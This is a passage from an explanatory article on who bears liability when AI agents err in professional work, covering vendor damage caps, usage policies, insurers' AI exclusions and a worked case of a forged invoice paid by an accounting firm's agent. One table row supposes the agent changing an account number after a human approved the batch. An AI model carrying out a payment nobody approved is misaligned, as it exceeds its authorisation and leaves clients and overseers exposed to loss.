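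Utah's trial assigns blame differently. The state has promised not to discipline the named prescriber, which makes it even more important that the company can pay for its system's mistakes.

### Vendors' terms

Vendors use their contracts to limit the damages they owe. A standard contract caps damages at 12 months of fees, according to Alex Goryachev, though large customers can often negotiate. The cap binds the firm that signed the contract but doesn't normally bind the firm's client, who may have no good claim against the vendor anyway.

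Some usage policies also require professional review. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bars tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review certain advice, including legal and medical advice, before it reaches consumers.

These clauses encourage sensible practice and also protect the vendor. If an intake agent gives bad legal advice, the vendor can say that the law firm broke the rules by letting it answer alone. That defence looks weaker if the vendor advertised the agent as able to work without supervision. A clause that requires review also does not ensure that the review is effective.

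### Insurance

A firm can try to insure against the remaining risk, but some insurers are becoming less willing to cover it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. Professionals usually rely on a separate errors and omissions (or malpractice) policy to cover mistakes in their work.

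An exclusion from the insurer Berkley matters more to professionals because it is written for policies that include errors and omissions cover. It excludes claims over the use of AI, the failure to notice AI-generated content from someone else, and breaches of legal duties about using AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). An accountant whose policy has this exclusion might have no cover for an agent's wrong payment, or even for failing to supervise the agent.

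In July nobody knew how many insurers would adopt AI exclusions, and no leading case had tested them. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies. But Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* says that insurers often file wording with regulators before deciding whether to use it, and that several have no current plans to apply theirs. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

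Seven of 13 lawyers' insurers said in a broker's survey that AI-related claims had risen over the past year, Bolivar reports in *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*. Together, the 13 insure more than 80% of America's 200 largest law firms by revenue. The seven-of-13 figure doesn't show how many claims there were or whether any involved agents.

Ropes & Gray notes that even a policy without an exclusion may not clearly cover a loss from software that acted alone, because insurers drafted most of the relevant wording with a human decision-maker in mind. Some insurers will also only cover firms that disclose how they use and control AI. A firm that tells its insurer that a person approves every payment, then switches off the approvals in a busy month, could be left uninsured.

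Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI system. Nobody can sue the software, but the policy could pay when a patient wins a claim against the company. How much it protects patients depends on its limits and exclusions, which the company doesn't appear to have published. The state could require a minimum amount of cover, much as English regulators do for law firms such as Garfield.Law.

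### A forged invoice in a batch of 60

Suppose a restaurant pays an accounting firm to handle its bills, and the firm uses an AI agent. A fraudster emails an invoice for $18,400 that looks like one from the restaurant's regular wine supplier but gives a new account number. The agent updates the supplier's details and puts the payment in a batch of 60. The approval screen shows names and amounts, but no account numbers. A bookkeeper spends ten minutes on the batch, an average of ten seconds per payment, and approves it. Three weeks later the real supplier phones to ask for its money.

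The fraudster owes the money but has disappeared. The restaurant's bank may owe nothing, because American payment law often lets a bank rely on the account number even when the name doesn't match. The Uniform Law Commission's *Study Committees* page lists a joint project with the American Law Institute on payment fraud under these rules.

The restaurant would therefore sue the accounting firm and would probably win. If the firm promised to pay only genuine invoices, it broke that promise even if it was careful. If it promised only reasonable care, the restaurant can point out that fake bank details are a familiar fraud and that a phone call to the supplier would have exposed this one.

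The bookkeeper was closest to the mistake, but she could not have spotted it from her screen. The restaurant could sue her personally, though the firm is better able to pay. If the firm dismissed her and kept the same screen, she would be a clear example of Elish's "moral crumple zone". A disciplinary body would do better to question the licensed accountant who let the agent change bank details without review.

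The firm could then try to recover its loss from the vendor. If it pays $6,000 a year for the agent and the contract caps damages at 12 months of fees, it can recover at most $6,000 and must cover the other $12,400 itself. Its professional liability policy may exclude losses caused by AI. Its crime policy may cover losses that occur when a fraudster deceives an employee, but the insurer could argue that the fraudster deceived only the agent.

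A few changes to the facts would move the responsibility:

| Changed fact | Who becomes more responsible | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The screen warned of new bank details, and the bookkeeper approved the payment anyway | The bookkeeper, and the firm as her employer | She had the information and the power to stop the payment |
| The agent changed the account number after she approved the batch | The vendor | The software carried out a payment that nobody had approved |
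| The vendor had advertised that the agent verifies new bank details | The vendor | The firm relied on a false claim, and a court may refuse to apply the cap if the vendor lied |
| The firm had switched off a rule that required a phone call | The firm | It removed a control that would have worked |
| The restaurant's owner had carelessly confirmed the new account number | The restaurant | A court that put 30% of the fault on the owner would cut a negligence award to $12,880 |
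| The firm noticed within an hour, and the bank froze the money | Nobody, or the firm for a small sum | There is little loss to recover |

In the original version, the outcome depends largely on why the screen left out the account numbers. If the firm hid them so that staff could approve batches faster, it has almost no defense against the restaurant's complaint and a weak claim against the vendor. If the vendor designed the screen that way and customers couldn't change it, the firm has a better claim against the vendor, but it would still have to explain to the restaurant why it bought a payment system that didn't show where the money was going.
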